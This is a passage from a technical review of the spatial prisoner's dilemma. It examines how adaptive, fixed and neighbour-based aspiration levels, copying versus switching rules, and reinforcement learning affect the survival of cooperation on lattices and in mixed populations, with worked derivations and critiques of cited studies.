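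The adaptive and fixed aspirations are also the same only at the start. By the time cooperation collapses, cooperators inside the clusters aspire to almost 4, and a fixed aspiration of 3.2 is already high enough to wipe out cooperation. Adaptation harms cooperation by raising players' aspirations out of a range in which cooperation can survive.

Adaptation can also lower aspirations that are too high, but this doesn't preserve cooperation when players can only cooperate or defect. A very high aspiration takes dozens of rounds to fall to a payoff that a cooperator can earn, and until then every cooperator is willing to copy a defector.

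Falling aspirations do help cooperation when players may also refuse to play. In the model by Shi and colleagues, a player who refuses, called a loner, earns 0.3 from each neighbour, or 1.2 in total. If the aspiration is fixed above 1.2, loners are never satisfied and rarely survive. An adaptive aspiration falls below 1.2, so loners become satisfied and spread at the defectors' expense, and cooperators survive in small clusters. Starting from equal shares of the three strategies, the adaptive model produced more cooperation than an earlier model with loners and fixed aspirations, especially when b was close to 2.

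### What a slower rate would change

Shi and colleagues used only h = 0.01, so the effect of the adaptation rate has to be inferred mostly from the formula. Slack shrinks in proportion to (1 − h)^t. A cooperator that earns 4 and starts with an aspiration of 1.6 stops tolerating even one defector after 88 rounds at h = 0.01, 876 rounds at h = 0.001 and 8,755 rounds at h = 0.0001. Making the rate ten times slower delays this point about tenfold but doesn't prevent it.

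This makes slow adaptation easy to misjudge in a simulation. With h below about 0.000009, the same cooperator would still tolerate a defector after 100,000 rounds, and cooperation might look stable only because the simulation had ended. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, found a similar problem in a model without aspirations, where players remain cooperators or defectors and learn where to move. Further training changed which learning rates produced travelling bands of players, so Zhang and Zhao don't treat the bands as a final outcome.

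A slower rate h also wouldn't stop the cascade that begins with one unsettled player. In the earlier example with A = 1.6 and b = 1.2, player X has three defecting neighbours and keeps switching strategy. The cascade begins if the aspiration of its neighbour Y passes 3.6 before X settles. The thresholds for both events are ratios that don't contain h, so a small h slows X and Y equally, and Y's aspiration still passes 3.6 before X settles.

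At A = 2.4 and b up to 1.2, slow adaptation might prevent the collapse of cooperation instead of only delaying it. Fixed aspirations let cooperators fill almost the whole lattice there. If cooperators also did so under slow adaptation, and everyone stopped changing strategy before aspirations passed 3, payoffs would stay constant and aspirations could then rise harmlessly. A cooperator earning 4 has only 47 rounds before its aspiration passes 3 at h = 0.01, but about 4,700 at h = 0.0001. A few remaining defectors in the wrong places could still keep a neighbour switching and start a cascade later, so settling the question needs a simulation.

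The damage from adaptation may not rise steadily with the rate h, because very fast adaptation could give a cooperator fewer chances to pick a defector. At h = 1, a cooperator whose payoff drops from 4 to 3 is dissatisfied for only one round, because its next aspiration is 3. It has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the defector in that round, and otherwise it accepts the loss. At any lower rate, its aspiration stays above 3 for as long as its payoff stays at 3, so it reconsiders every round until it picks the defector.

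The only other adaptation rate used on this lattice is h = 0.05, in Shi and colleagues' model with loners. In the simulation where the loners died out early, defectors took over within about 200 rounds. At h = 0.01, the collapse had only begun by then. Faster adaptation should speed up the collapse, but the temptation and the starting mixture also differed, so the two simulations are weak evidence about the effect of the rate itself.

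### Why slow adaptation helps a pair but not a lattice

With two players, slow adaptation helps because it keeps both of them dissatisfied with mutual defection long enough to return to cooperation together.

On the lattice, slow adaptation also keeps players dissatisfied, but their dissatisfaction has different consequences. Suppose b is 1.2 and a lone defector sits among cooperators who are all used to earning 4. One of the defector's neighbours, player V, now earns 3 and is dissatisfied. V has one aspiration for its total payoff and one strategy for all four neighbours, so it can't tell which neighbour caused the loss or respond to that neighbour alone. If V defects, the original defector's payoff falls from 4.8 to 3.6, but V's three other neighbours, who had cooperated with V, each lose 1 as well and become dissatisfied.

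The original defector may be disappointed with 3.6 if it has got used to 4.8. In a two-player game where disappointed players switch actions, it would then go back to cooperating. Under the copying rule, it first compares its payoff with a neighbour's. Its three remaining cooperating neighbours earn 3 at most, and with K = 0.1 it copies one of them only about once in 400 tries. V earns 3.6, but copying V means continuing to defect. The retaliation therefore rarely makes the defector cooperate.

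Much of this depends on copying. Under win-stay-lose-shift, cooperation in this model cannot collapse permanently to zero. If everyone on the lattice defected, aspirations would fall towards 0 without reaching it, so all players would stay dissatisfied and switch to cooperation in the next round. This argument doesn't determine how much cooperation there would be on average.

### Learners who do not copy

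Cimini and Sánchez (2014) come closest to a direct test in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*. They simulated 1,000 players with about ten neighbours each on lattices, on scale-free networks, and in a well-mixed population whose links changed after every round. The payoffs were T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, and half the players cooperated at first.

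Each player has one probability of cooperating after it has defected and another for after it has cooperated. The second probability depends on how many neighbours cooperated in the last round. Players adjust these probabilities by a version of Bush–Mosteller learning, at a learning rate of 0.1. They know their own actions and payoffs but not what their neighbours earn. Aspirations here are averages per neighbour:

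| Aspiration | Cooperation level | Does the network matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at −0.25, below P | None in the well-mixed population, some on fixed networks | Yes |
| Fixed at 0.5, between P and R | About 30% | No |
| Fixed at 1.25, between R and T | About 50% | No |
| Starts at 0.5, adapts with h = 0.2 | About 20% | No |

Adaptation reduced cooperation by about a third compared with a fixed aspiration of 0.5, but cooperation did not collapse. Players' average aspiration stayed between P and R.

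The loss also seems to have the opposite cause from the one on the copying lattice, because here aspirations fall from 0.5 to about 0.2. With these payoffs, two linked cooperators earn 2 between them, a cooperator and a defector earn 1, and two defectors earn 0. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the average payoff therefore equals the fraction of cooperators. An adaptive aspiration is a running average of payoffs, so when 20% of players cooperate, the average aspiration must settle at about 0.2. A defector that meets a few cooperators is then more easily satisfied. This fits the general pattern Cimini and Sánchez report, that higher aspirations lead to more cooperation. They give no result for an aspiration fixed at 0.2, so we can't tell whether adaptation does any harm beyond lowering the level.

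Defection also spreads much less among these learners. In a version with fixed aspirations, Cimini and Sánchez made 20% of the players defect permanently, and cooperation in the whole population fell from 30% to 25%. With 40% permanent defectors, it fell to 20%. The remaining players still cooperated about a third of the time in both cases, so nearly all of the decline came from the permanent defectors. On the copying lattice with adaptive aspirations, starting with 5% defectors is usually enough to eliminate cooperation.

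Small, rare random changes to the players' probabilities made little difference either. Adding some *best response*, in which a player shifts towards whichever action would have earned more against its neighbours' last actions, reduced cooperation. A population using best response alone always ended in complete defection, although its players don't copy anyone. So not copying others isn't enough to sustain cooperation. Players also have to give up defecting when it earns less than they aspire to, even though cooperating would have earned them still less in that round.

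This is good evidence that cooperation can last on a network when aspirations adapt. It is weaker evidence that copying causes the collapse, because the model also differs from Shi and colleagues' lattice model in other ways. Its players have more neighbours and a real sucker's payoff, react gradually, and adapt their aspirations 20 times as fast. Cimini and Sánchez tested copying with the same payoffs and networks, and it often ended in complete defection, but those players had no aspirations.

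Under other conditions, a network can increase cooperation among learners. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, placed 100 Bush–Mosteller learners with fixed aspirations on a ring, and compared keeping the same neighbours with moving everyone to a random position after each round. Keeping the same neighbours clearly increased cooperation when each player had two neighbours and a cooperator paid 1 to give each neighbour 6. The advantage shrank with more neighbours and almost disappeared when the benefit was 2.

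The network helps when cooperators can meet their aspiration despite having some defecting neighbours. In the main example, the aspiration was 1 per neighbour. With a benefit of 6, a cooperator with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour averages 2 per neighbour and is satisfied. With a benefit of 2, the same cooperator averages 0 and is dissatisfied, and even with two cooperating neighbours it would only just meet its aspiration.

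Adaptation could remove that slack. A cooperator with two cooperating neighbours and a benefit of 6 averages 5 per round. If its aspiration started at 1, it would pass 2 after 29 rounds with h = 0.01, or after two rounds with h = 0.2. If one neighbour then defected, the cooperator's payoff would fall below its aspiration. Ezaki and Masuda did not simulate this. They also averaged cooperation over the first 25 rounds in their wider tests, so at h = 0.01 the effect would hardly have had time to appear. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper with the same kind of learner, also used 25 rounds for its lattice of 100 players.

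### Why newer studies don't settle the question

Recent work on learning in networked games has mostly moved away from aspirations. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) presents Bush–Mosteller learning as an early model and Q-learning as the more influential approach. A Q-learner keeps a score for each action in each situation it can recognize and usually picks the action with the highest score.

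The two kinds of learning are closely related. If a Q-learner ignores the future and recognizes only one situation, it updates the score of the action it has just taken by

new score = old score + α(payoff − old score)

This is the formula for an adaptive aspiration, with the learning rate α in place of h. However, a Q-learner keeps a separate running average for each action, while an aspiration is a single average of the payoffs from all the player's actions. When payoffs fall, a player with an aspiration becomes dissatisfied regardless of what the other action is worth. A Q-learner switches only if the other action now has a higher average, apart from occasional random experiments.

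Results about α therefore don't carry over directly to h. Even so, Zheng and colleagues describe a difference from the aspiration models. Slow learning combined with concern for future payoffs favours cooperation among Q-learners both in pairs and on a network, in a lattice public goods game where players may opt out.

Three other recent studies come close to the subject without testing it:

- *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses independent Q-learners, who have no aspiration level.
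- *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025) includes Bush–Mosteller learners, but they learn whether to cut a link. The paper defines their aspiration as a constant and later describes the same number, 1.1, as a factor for updating aspirations, so it is unclear which one the simulations used.
- *Evolution of cooperation in enterprise resource-sharing networks with dynamic participation* (2026) compares aspiration levels on a 100 by 100 lattice of firms that can become inactive. An intermediate level kept the most firms active and gave the largest cooperative clusters, much like the fixed aspirations of Liu and colleagues.

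### Tests that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to vary h in the two-strategy lattice model while keeping everything else the same. Nobody seems to have replaced copying with switching in that model, which would most directly test whether the collapse depends on copying. Two changes to the aspiration rule also remain untested, though the formulas give some idea of their effects.

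One possible change is to cap aspirations. If no aspiration could rise above 3, a cooperator with one defecting neighbour would always be satisfied. In the example with X and Y, Y earns at least 3.6 as a defector, so it would stay satisfied too and the chain would stop there. A cap between 2b and 3 would still leave defectors with two cooperating neighbours dissatisfied, and fixed aspirations in that range can eliminate a block of defectors. This looks like the most promising change, but it works only if b is below 1.5 and the cap lies in that range.

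The other is to let aspirations fall faster than they rise. Until the chain starts, X's aspiration only falls and Y's only rises, so the falling rate affects only X and the rising rate affects only Y. At b = 1.2, if aspirations fell 8% faster than they rose, X would on average settle before Y became unsettled. A small asymmetry could therefore stop a cascade that begins with a single player. But it would do little for a cooperator that has already lost its slack. After a lasting drop in payoff, that cooperator would remain dissatisfied unless it also tolerated small shortfalls.

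No other group seems to have replicated the collapse, either. The closest attempt is the simulation with h = 0.05, which comes from the same team. Shi and colleagues published the raw data behind their figures, and a full simulation involves only about a billion player updates, so another group could repeat the experiment on an ordinary computer.

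## What changes when aspirations follow neighbours instead of one's own past?

When lattice players compare themselves with their neighbours and switch strategy if they are doing worse, cooperation survives at a modest level. In the main model of this kind, roughly a quarter of the players cooperate even at high temptation. Hardly any of these cooperators are satisfied, and players constantly change strategy. When aspirations follow the average payoff of a whole population, the outcome depends mostly on whether players keep the same partner and how they react to disappointment.

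### Keeping up with the neighbours

In the model of Amaral and colleagues, one randomly chosen player at a time compares its total payoff with the average total of its neighbours. The usual copying formula then gives the probability that it switches to the opposite strategy, with this average replacing a single neighbour's payoff. At K = 0.1, a player switches more than 99% of the time if it earns 0.5 less than the average, and less than 1% of the time if it earns 0.5 more. The rule is based on the idea that people expect less in a crisis and more when everyone around them is doing well.

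An aspiration based on neighbours' payoffs has no memory, so it has no adaptation rate h and changes as soon as those payoffs do. When aspirations follow a player's own past, the aspiration of a cooperator in the middle of a cluster rises only gradually to match its payoff. Here the two are equal from the start, because the cooperator and its neighbours all earn 4, so the cooperator switches strategy half the time. Large clusters therefore break up almost at once, and cooperation does not rise and then collapse.

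Amaral and colleagues simulated 10,000 players on a square lattice with K = 0.1 and a temptation b of up to 2. Cooperation fell smoothly as b rose but never reached zero, whereas it does in the older copying model. Cooperators also survived at every sucker's payoff between −1 and 1. The lowest cooperation level was about 0.2, in the prisoner's dilemma. The initial share of cooperators did not affect the outcome.

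Comparison with neighbours reduces cooperation when temptation is low. Cooperation begins to fall at a b of about 0.6, where defecting against a cooperator still earns less than cooperating, and the copying model produces more cooperation in this range. Some players defect even in games where cooperating is always the better choice. If everyone cooperated, everyone would earn exactly what they aspire to, and half of the players who reconsidered would switch to defection.

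The shape of the network also matters little. Amaral and colleagues repeated the simulations on scale-free networks with an average of 2.7 links per player, using both total payoffs and payoffs per neighbour. These networks had only a small effect on cooperation, although they greatly increase it among players who copy others, at least with total payoffs. Letting players compare themselves with a larger group, up to the average of the whole lattice, didn't change much.

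### How a defector among defectors becomes a cooperator

Cooperators in this model don't protect one another in clusters, so something else must keep producing them. Amaral and colleagues looked for it in the simplest case, a single cooperator among defectors in the weak prisoner's dilemma, with almost no noise:

| Player | Own payoff | Neighbours' average | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cooperator | 0 | b | Switches to defection |
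| Its four neighbours | b | 0 | Keep defecting |
| The four defectors diagonal to it | 0 | b/2 | Switch to cooperation |
| The four defectors two steps away in a straight line | 0 | b/4 | Switch to cooperation |
| Defectors further away | 0 | 0 | Switch half the time |

The defectors two steps from the cooperator still earn nothing, but each now has a neighbour who earns b by exploiting the cooperator. This makes them dissatisfied, and under this rule a dissatisfied defector can only switch to cooperation. Cooperation therefore skips the cooperator's immediate neighbours, who profit from exploiting it, and spreads to the defectors two steps away.

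The simulations update one player at a time, so the eight outer defectors don't all switch together. If one of the diagonal defectors switches first, it still earns 0 because all its neighbours defect, and two of those neighbours now earn 2b each by exploiting two cooperators. The new cooperator's payoff is now even further below its aspiration, so it will go back to defecting when its turn comes. It is dissatisfied with both strategies, like the players who alternate under a fixed aspiration that neither strategy can meet.

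This roughly explains the checkerboard-like patterns that Amaral and colleagues saw on the lattice. If satisfied defectors occupy all the black squares of a chessboard, a player on a white square earns 0 whatever it does, while its neighbours usually earn something, so it alternates between cooperating and defecting. At any moment, cooperators hold about half of the white squares, or a quarter of the board. The paper's snapshot, at a temptation of 1.1 and a sucker's payoff of −0.01, has a cooperation level of about 0.25.

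A perfect chessboard wouldn't last, because in about one round in sixteen all four white neighbours of a given black square defect at once. The player on the black square then earns 0, as its neighbours do, and if it reconsiders, it switches half the time. This may be why the patterns stay small and local.

### The level of cooperation at low noise

Amaral and colleagues also estimated the cooperation level without simulations, for very low noise and very high temptation. They assumed that cooperators are scattered at random and make up a fraction p of the players.

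Take a defector with n cooperating neighbours, which earns nb. None of its neighbours gains anything from playing with it, so their payoffs come from their three other games. On average, 3p of those games are against cooperators. A cooperating neighbour therefore earns 3p and a defecting one 3pb, and the defector is dissatisfied if

[3np + 3(4 − n)pb] / 4 > nb

A defector with no cooperating neighbours (n = 0) meets this condition as long as anybody cooperates. When b is very high, a defector with one cooperating neighbour meets it only if p is above 4/9, and a defector with more than one never does. So while p is below 4/9, a defector switches only if none of its four neighbours cooperates, which has probability (1 − p)⁴.

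A cooperator with n cooperating neighbours earns n. Its neighbours also gain from playing with it, so their average payoff is

(1 + 3p)[n + (4 − n)b] / 4

If b is high enough, this is more than n unless all four neighbours cooperate. A cooperator therefore switches with probability 1 − p⁴. The cooperation level is steady when equal numbers of players switch in each direction:

(1 − p)⁵ = p(1 − p⁴)

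The solution is p ≈ 0.245. Amaral and colleagues give about 0.209, but their printed equation mistakenly has 3p in the term for cooperators with three cooperating neighbours, where their assumptions lead to 4p³.

"Very high" here means a temptation above about 3.9, almost twice the highest value in the simulations. For b between about 1.3 and 3.9, three cooperating neighbours are enough to satisfy a cooperator. The balance then becomes

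(1 − p)⁵ = p[1 − p⁴ − 4p³(1 − p)]

and the solution is exactly 1/4. This is as close to the simulations as one could expect from a calculation that ignores the checkerboards.

By the same calculation, when a quarter of the players cooperate, only about 5% of cooperators have the three or four cooperating neighbours they need to be satisfied. The other 95% will defect the next time they reconsider, so a player typically cooperates for about one round. The share of cooperators stays at a quarter only because about 32% of defectors switch to cooperation. At b = 1.5, the average player earns about 1.4, compared with 4 if everyone cooperated.

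### How much of this is random switching?

If all players defected, they would all earn 0 and aspire to 0, so each would switch to cooperation with probability one half. Universal defection therefore can't last, however large the temptation to defect. Cooperators are certain to survive under this rule, and the only open questions are how many there are and why.

Ties like this account for only a small part of the cooperation on the lattice. A defector without cooperating neighbours is in a tie only if none of the eight players two steps away cooperates. If a quarter of the players cooperate at random, the chance of that is 0.75⁸, or 10%, and only half of the tied players switch. Including the rarer ties among defectors who do have a cooperating neighbour, random choices between equal payoffs make up about 6% of all switches to cooperation. Nearly all the rest come from defectors who earn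 less than their neighbours.

In a well-mixed population the answer is completely different. If everyone plays everyone, a cooperator earns p per game and a defector earns pb, so the average is p² + p(1 − p)b. A defector is above this average by p²(b − 1), and a cooperator is below it by p(1 − p)(b − 1). Putting these gaps into the switching formula gives the rate at which the cooperation level changes:

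dp/dt = (1 − p) / (1 + exp[p²(b − 1)/K]) − p / (1 + exp[−p(1 − p)(b − 1)/K])

The first term counts defectors who start cooperating, and the second counts cooperators who start defecting. (Amaral and colleagues print the formulas for the defector's payoff and the average payoff the wrong way round, but their final equation is correct.)

Whenever b is above 1, every defector earns more than the average. No defector has any reason to switch, so every switch to cooperation is a mistake, and cooperation shrinks as mistakes become rarer. At b = 2, the equation settles at these levels:

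| Noise (K) | Cooperation level |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 |

Cooperation declines slowly because, when cooperators are few, they raise defectors' payoffs only slightly above the average, which makes mistakes more likely again. It still falls to zero as the noise K approaches zero. On the lattice, however, Amaral and colleagues got similar results with almost no noise.

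They take the resemblance between the well-mixed curve and the lattice curves as a sign of a common mechanism, but the two agree at K = 0.1 for different reasons. The well-mixed equation also uses payoffs per game, while the lattice uses totals from four games, so K = 0.1 represents four times as much noise in the well-mixed case. The lattice adds an element of chance, because some defectors happen to have no cooperator next to them and see others who do.

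### Aspiring to the average of a population

Some defectors can be unlucky even without a lattice. In *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* (Vega-Redondo and Palomino, 1999), the members of a large population meet a new partner in every round. They share one aspiration, which follows a summary of the population's state, such as its average payoff. Dissatisfied players switch at a higher rate the further their payoffs fall below this aspiration. The population converges under quite general conditions. If players respond strongly enough, a constant share of them cooperates in the long run, but this share is always less than half.

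A simple case shows where the limit of one half comes from. Suppose the aspiration A equals the average payoff and lies between P and R. Two groups are then dissatisfied: cooperators who met a defector and earned S, and defectors who met each other and earned P. Their shares of the population are p(1 − p) and (1 − p)². If f is the switching rate for a given shortfall, the two flows balance when

p × f(A − S) = (1 − p) × f(A − P)

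Exploited cooperators fall further short of the average payoff A than mutual defectors do, so they switch strategy faster. The flows between cooperation and defection therefore balance only when the share of cooperators, p, is below one half. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and a switching rate proportional to the shortfall, p is about 31%. The population is well mixed, as in the previous equation, but here a defector's payoff depends on a single partner, so it can fall below the average even without mistakes.

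Full cooperation becomes possible when partners stay together. Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, modelled an economy of many separate markets, each with the same two competing firms. Firms need at least average profits to survive in the long run, so the average sets their aspiration. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, Dixon's theorem says that practically all pairs end up cooperating if four conditions hold:

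- No pair can earn more in total than two cooperators do, so T + S is at most 2R.
- In the long run, aspirations are at least the average profit of the economy and at most R.
- A dissatisfied firm always has some minimum chance of choosing each strategy.
- At some point, at least a small share of the pairs cooperate.

Under these conditions, two cooperators each earn R, which is never below the average, so they have no reason to change. In any other pair, at least one firm eventually falls below the average and starts experimenting. Sooner or later both firms in the pair try cooperating at the same time, and then they stop experimenting. Cooperating pairs accumulate, which raises the average that everyone else has to meet.

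Dixon gives examples in which some of these conditions fail. If dissatisfied firms always choose the best reply to their competitor, they always choose defection, and no new cooperating pairs form. Even a tiny chance of choosing otherwise restores the result. If firms aspired to the highest profit that any firm had ever made, cooperators could also be dissatisfied, because that profit might be T.

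The last condition matters when the victim of exploitation loses a lot. With R = 2, P = 1, T = 3 and S = −3, an exploiting firm and its victim earn 0 on average. If enough pairs are exploitative, the economy-wide average is below 1, and mutual defectors are content. If no pair cooperates, the victims gradually switch to defection until every pair is defecting. But if some pairs cooperate, the average climbs back above 1 as the exploitative pairs disappear, and the mutual defectors become dissatisfied again.

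Oechssler (2002), in *Cooperation as a result of learning with aspiration levels*, likewise combined lasting pairs with aspirations set by the population's average payoff. Results of this kind don't carry over to a lattice, even though players there also keep the same partners, because a cooperator on a lattice is exposed to its neighbours' conflicts with other players. In Dixon's economy, only one other firm's choice directly affects a firm's profit, so a pair that has settled on cooperation is safe from what happens in other markets.

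### Comparing with a partner or with a stranger

In 1959 the social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley observed that people's standards change with whom they compare themselves to. Posch (2001), in *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation*, examined how much this choice matters in a large population without a network, where players meet a new partner every round.

In one version, each player compares its last payoff with that of the partner it is about to play. Whoever earned less switches, and then the two play each other. In the other version, each player compares itself with one randomly chosen member of the population and then plays somebody else. In both, players with equal payoffs keep their strategies. Posch proved that everyone cooperates in the long run in the first version, while everyone defects in the second. Posch's equations give the following cooperation levels if half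 the players cooperate in round 1:

| Round | Compared with the partner | Compared with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 38% | 38% |
| 5 | 62% | 24% |
| 10 | 87% | 17% |

The important case is when a player who has just earned P from mutual defection meets one who has just earned R from mutual cooperation. The defector earned less, so it switches to cooperation. In the first version, it then plays the cooperator it compared itself with, and both earn R. In the second, it plays someone else, who may well be a defector.

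Exploitation dies out in the first version too. Let s be the share of players who earn S in a round. A player earns S in the next round in only two cases. Either it had R and its partner had S, in which case the partner switches to defection, or it had P and its partner had T, in which case the player itself switches to cooperation. Every exploited player has one exploiter, so the shares earning S and T are equal, and the next value of s is

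s(1 − 2s)

Exploitation shrinks towards zero, though more and more slowly. Once it is rare, players can remain in mutual defection only by meeting others who also earned P. If the share of such players is small, meetings between them are much rarer still, so mutual defection disappears too.

Posch also added players who always defect. Some cooperation survived as long as these defectors made up less than half of the population. Rare defectors alternate between T and P, so they earn less than the other players if T + P is below 2R. The same condition protects a population of Pavlov players from defectors. Pavlov players need to keep meeting the same partner for their reactions to work, whereas Posch's players can cooperate with strangers whose last payoff they know.

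### Different reactions on a grid

The model by Amaral and colleagues differs in two ways from the lattice model in which rising aspirations destroy cooperation. Players base their aspirations on their neighbours' payoffs instead of their own past, and they switch strategies instead of copying. Either change could explain why cooperation survives. Switching lets extinct strategies return, which would prevent complete collapse with almost any aspiration. Two older models combine social aspirations with other reactions.

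Lupi (1998), in *The Propagation of Cooperation in a Model of Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, placed pairs of competing firms on the squares of a grid with joined edges. Firms earning at least the average profit keep their strategy, while the others copy a neighbour. Almost all of the many variations Lupi tried supported cooperation, so copying is compatible with cooperation when aspirations follow an average. However, Lupi's firms compete only within their own square and use the grid only to find someone to copy. A firm that copies defection therefore doesn't lower profits on neighbouring squares, whereas defection cascades on the ordinary lattice because each new defector lowers its neighbours' payoffs.

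*Cooperation in a Multi-Dimensional Local Interaction Model*, by Tieman, Houba and van der Laan, places players on a two-dimensional grid, where each plays with its eight neighbours. A player compares its average payoff with what those neighbours earned from playing with it. It cooperates next if it did better and defects if it did worse. This "win cooperate, lose defect" rule is a multiplayer relative of tit-for-tat.

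A defector with at least one cooperating neighbour always does better than its opponents, because it earns T from that neighbour, who gets only S. It therefore starts cooperating. A cooperator with at least one defecting neighbour always does worse than its opponents, so it starts defecting. Every player on a border between the two strategies switches when its turn comes, so borders move back and forth at random until one strategy has taken over. Tieman and colleagues proved that if the starting strategies are random, the population is equally likely to end in full cooperation or full defection. The size of the temptation does not affect these odds.

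Both this model and that of Amaral and colleagues base a player's aspiration on its neighbours' payoffs, though Tieman and colleagues count only the neighbours' games with that player. One model leads to a permanent mixture and the other ends at random in one of two extremes, so knowing whose payoffs set the aspiration is not enough to predict the outcome.

### Copying a neighbour's aspiration

Players might also copy a successful neighbour's aspiration along with its strategy. The best-known simulation of something like this is *Heterogeneous aspirations promote cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (Perc and Wang, 2010), but it uses "aspiration" to mean how strongly a player prefers successful neighbours as models. Its model has no payoff threshold at which a player is satisfied, and every player reconsiders in every round, as in the older copying model.

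A player with preference w picks a neighbour with a probability proportional to

exp(w × neighbour's payoff)

and then decides whether to copy it by the usual formula. If w = 0, each of four neighbours has a 25% chance of being picked. If w = 1 and the neighbours earn 3, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one has a chance of 87%.

The payoffs are R = 1, T = 1 + r, S = −r and P = 0, so a larger r makes the dilemma harsher. Without any preference, cooperators on a square lattice die out once r reaches 0.022. Perc and Wang mostly used r = 0.02, just below this limit, where 18% of players cooperate without the preference. When about half of the players had a preference of w = 1 and the rest chose at random, cooperation rose to 87%, and cooperators survived up to r = 0.31. Giving everyone the preference worked almost as well. Results were similar on random regular and small-world networks.

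The preference helps defectors at first, since they do best while they have many scattered cooperators to exploit. Cooperation falls to between 20% and 30% before it recovers. The recovery depends on the edges of the surviving clusters. On a straight border with r = 0.02, a cooperator earns 2.98 and has neighbours earning 4, 2.98, 2.98 and 1.02, the last a defector. With w = 1, the cooperator picks that defector only 3% of the time. The defector picks the cooperator 75% of the time, because its other neighbours are defectors who earn at most 1.02. If they chose at random, each would pick the other 25% of the time.

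In a second version, Perc and Wang gave each player its own w, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.167. A player who copied a neighbour's strategy also copied its w. Within a few hundred rounds, the values narrowed to a small range, and eventually nearly all players had the same w.

Perc and Wang describe the surviving value of w as intermediate, but they also report that the final cooperation level agreed well with the first model when everyone had w = 1. That value is three standard deviations above the starting mean, so evolution may have favoured players with an unusually strong preference for success. Perc and Wang acknowledge that this version doesn't reproduce the benefit of mixed preferences, since the variety disappears.

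These results don't show whether copying an aspiration *level* would protect cooperation on a lattice. Tanabe and Masuda's players inherit a starting aspiration, but in a population without a network. *Coevolutionary dynamics of aspiration and strategy in spatial repeated public goods games* (Wu, Fu and Wang, 2018) comes closer, because aspirations and strategies evolve together in a spatial population. Its players contribute to a common pool several times in a row and can base each decision on what others in their neighbourhood did before. A disappointed cooperator can therefore respond to defectors within the same game, which players in the other lattice models here cannot do.

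## Do other responses to dissatisfaction protect cooperation better?

Some do, although few researchers have tested them with adaptive aspirations. Players who switch strategy on their own judgement can't get stuck in universal defection, but on a square lattice with four neighbours they cooperate less than half the time. In models without an aspiration level, players who care about their neighbours' payoffs can reach full cooperation. Cooperation also does well when dissatisfied players can move away or treat each neighbour differently, and it survived in two models that combine such responses with adaptive aspirations.

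### One threshold for several games

With a single partner, a Pavlov player reacts only to what that partner did. On a lattice, some of the player's four neighbours may cooperate while others defect, so the player has to base one decision on four results. The usual method is to add up the payoffs and compare the total with a single threshold.

Fort and Viola, in *Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata*, a paper of 2005, did this on a 100 by 100 lattice. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection −1. A defector gains τ from a cooperator, who loses the same amount, and τ is greater than 1. Players keep their strategy if their total is above 0 and switch if it is below. How many cooperating neighbours a player needs then depends only on whether τ is above or below 3:

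| Temptation (τ) | A cooperator needs | A defector needs | Cooperation level, all update at once | Cooperation level, players update in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.485 | 0.34 |
| Above 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Cooperation therefore changes little over a wide range of temptation values, but it is never high. With these payoffs, if a share p of the players cooperate, the average payoff per game is 2p − 1. This is negative at every level in the table, so the average player falls short of the threshold.

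Suppose everyone cooperates and player X defects by accident. If τ is 2, X earns 8 and each of its neighbours earns 1. X and its four neighbours are all satisfied, so X keeps exploiting them indefinitely.

If τ is 4, the neighbours earn −1 and switch to defection. In a two-player game, both Pavlov players would then return to cooperation. On the lattice, X does switch back, because all its neighbours defect, but each of those neighbours still has three other partners who cooperate. The neighbours therefore earn 11, are satisfied and keep defecting. Their cooperating partners become dissatisfied and defect too, so defection spreads outwards by one step every round.

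When τ is below 3, small groups of defectors stay contained. Two defectors who touch only at a corner turn the two players between them into defectors, and the resulting block of four is stable. A three-by-three block of defectors repeats a three-round cycle without affecting anyone outside it. A random starting mixture contains too many such disturbances for the lattice to settle. Fort and Viola found that 6-by-6 lattices often reached a state where everyone was satisfied, but large ones did not.

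The cooperation level can be estimated by assuming that cooperators are scattered at random. If τ is above 3, a cooperator switches unless all four neighbours cooperate, and a defector switches only if none does. Amaral and colleagues' model has the same conditions at very high temptation, so the estimate is again 0.245. If τ is below 3, a cooperator switches when at least two neighbours defect and a defector when at least three do. The flows in the two directions balance when

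p[6p²(1 − p)² + 4p(1 − p)³ + (1 − p)⁴] = (1 − p)[4p(1 − p)³ + (1 − p)⁴]

This reduces to 7p² = 1, so p is about 0.378. Fort and Viola give higher estimates, 0.342 and 0.430, because their equations leave out the number of ways to arrange the neighbours. (Two defectors can occupy four places in six ways, hence the 6.) The corrected values are close to those from simulations in which players update in turn. The extra cooperation under simultaneous updating must come from lattice patterns that the estimate ignores.

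More neighbours allow more cooperation, but only at lower temptation (τ). With eight neighbours, the cooperation level was 0.563 for τ below 5/3, and with twelve it was about 0.8 for τ below 7/5.

Pereira and Martinez (2009), in *Pavlovian Prisoner's Dilemma in one-dimensional cellular automata*, used the same kind of payoffs and threshold for 1,000 players in a line, varying the number of neighbours. Depending on the temptation and the starting mix of strategies, either most players ended up cooperating or the share of cooperators stayed near one half while many kept switching. Widespread defection never lasted, because defectors surrounded by defectors earn a negative total and switch.

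They also found that a population starting with 10% cooperators ends at the same level as one starting with 90%. Under the game's payoffs, a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours is satisfied exactly when a defector with n defecting neighbours is dissatisfied, so, ties aside, both make the same choice in the next round. Reversing every player's starting strategy therefore makes no difference after one round.

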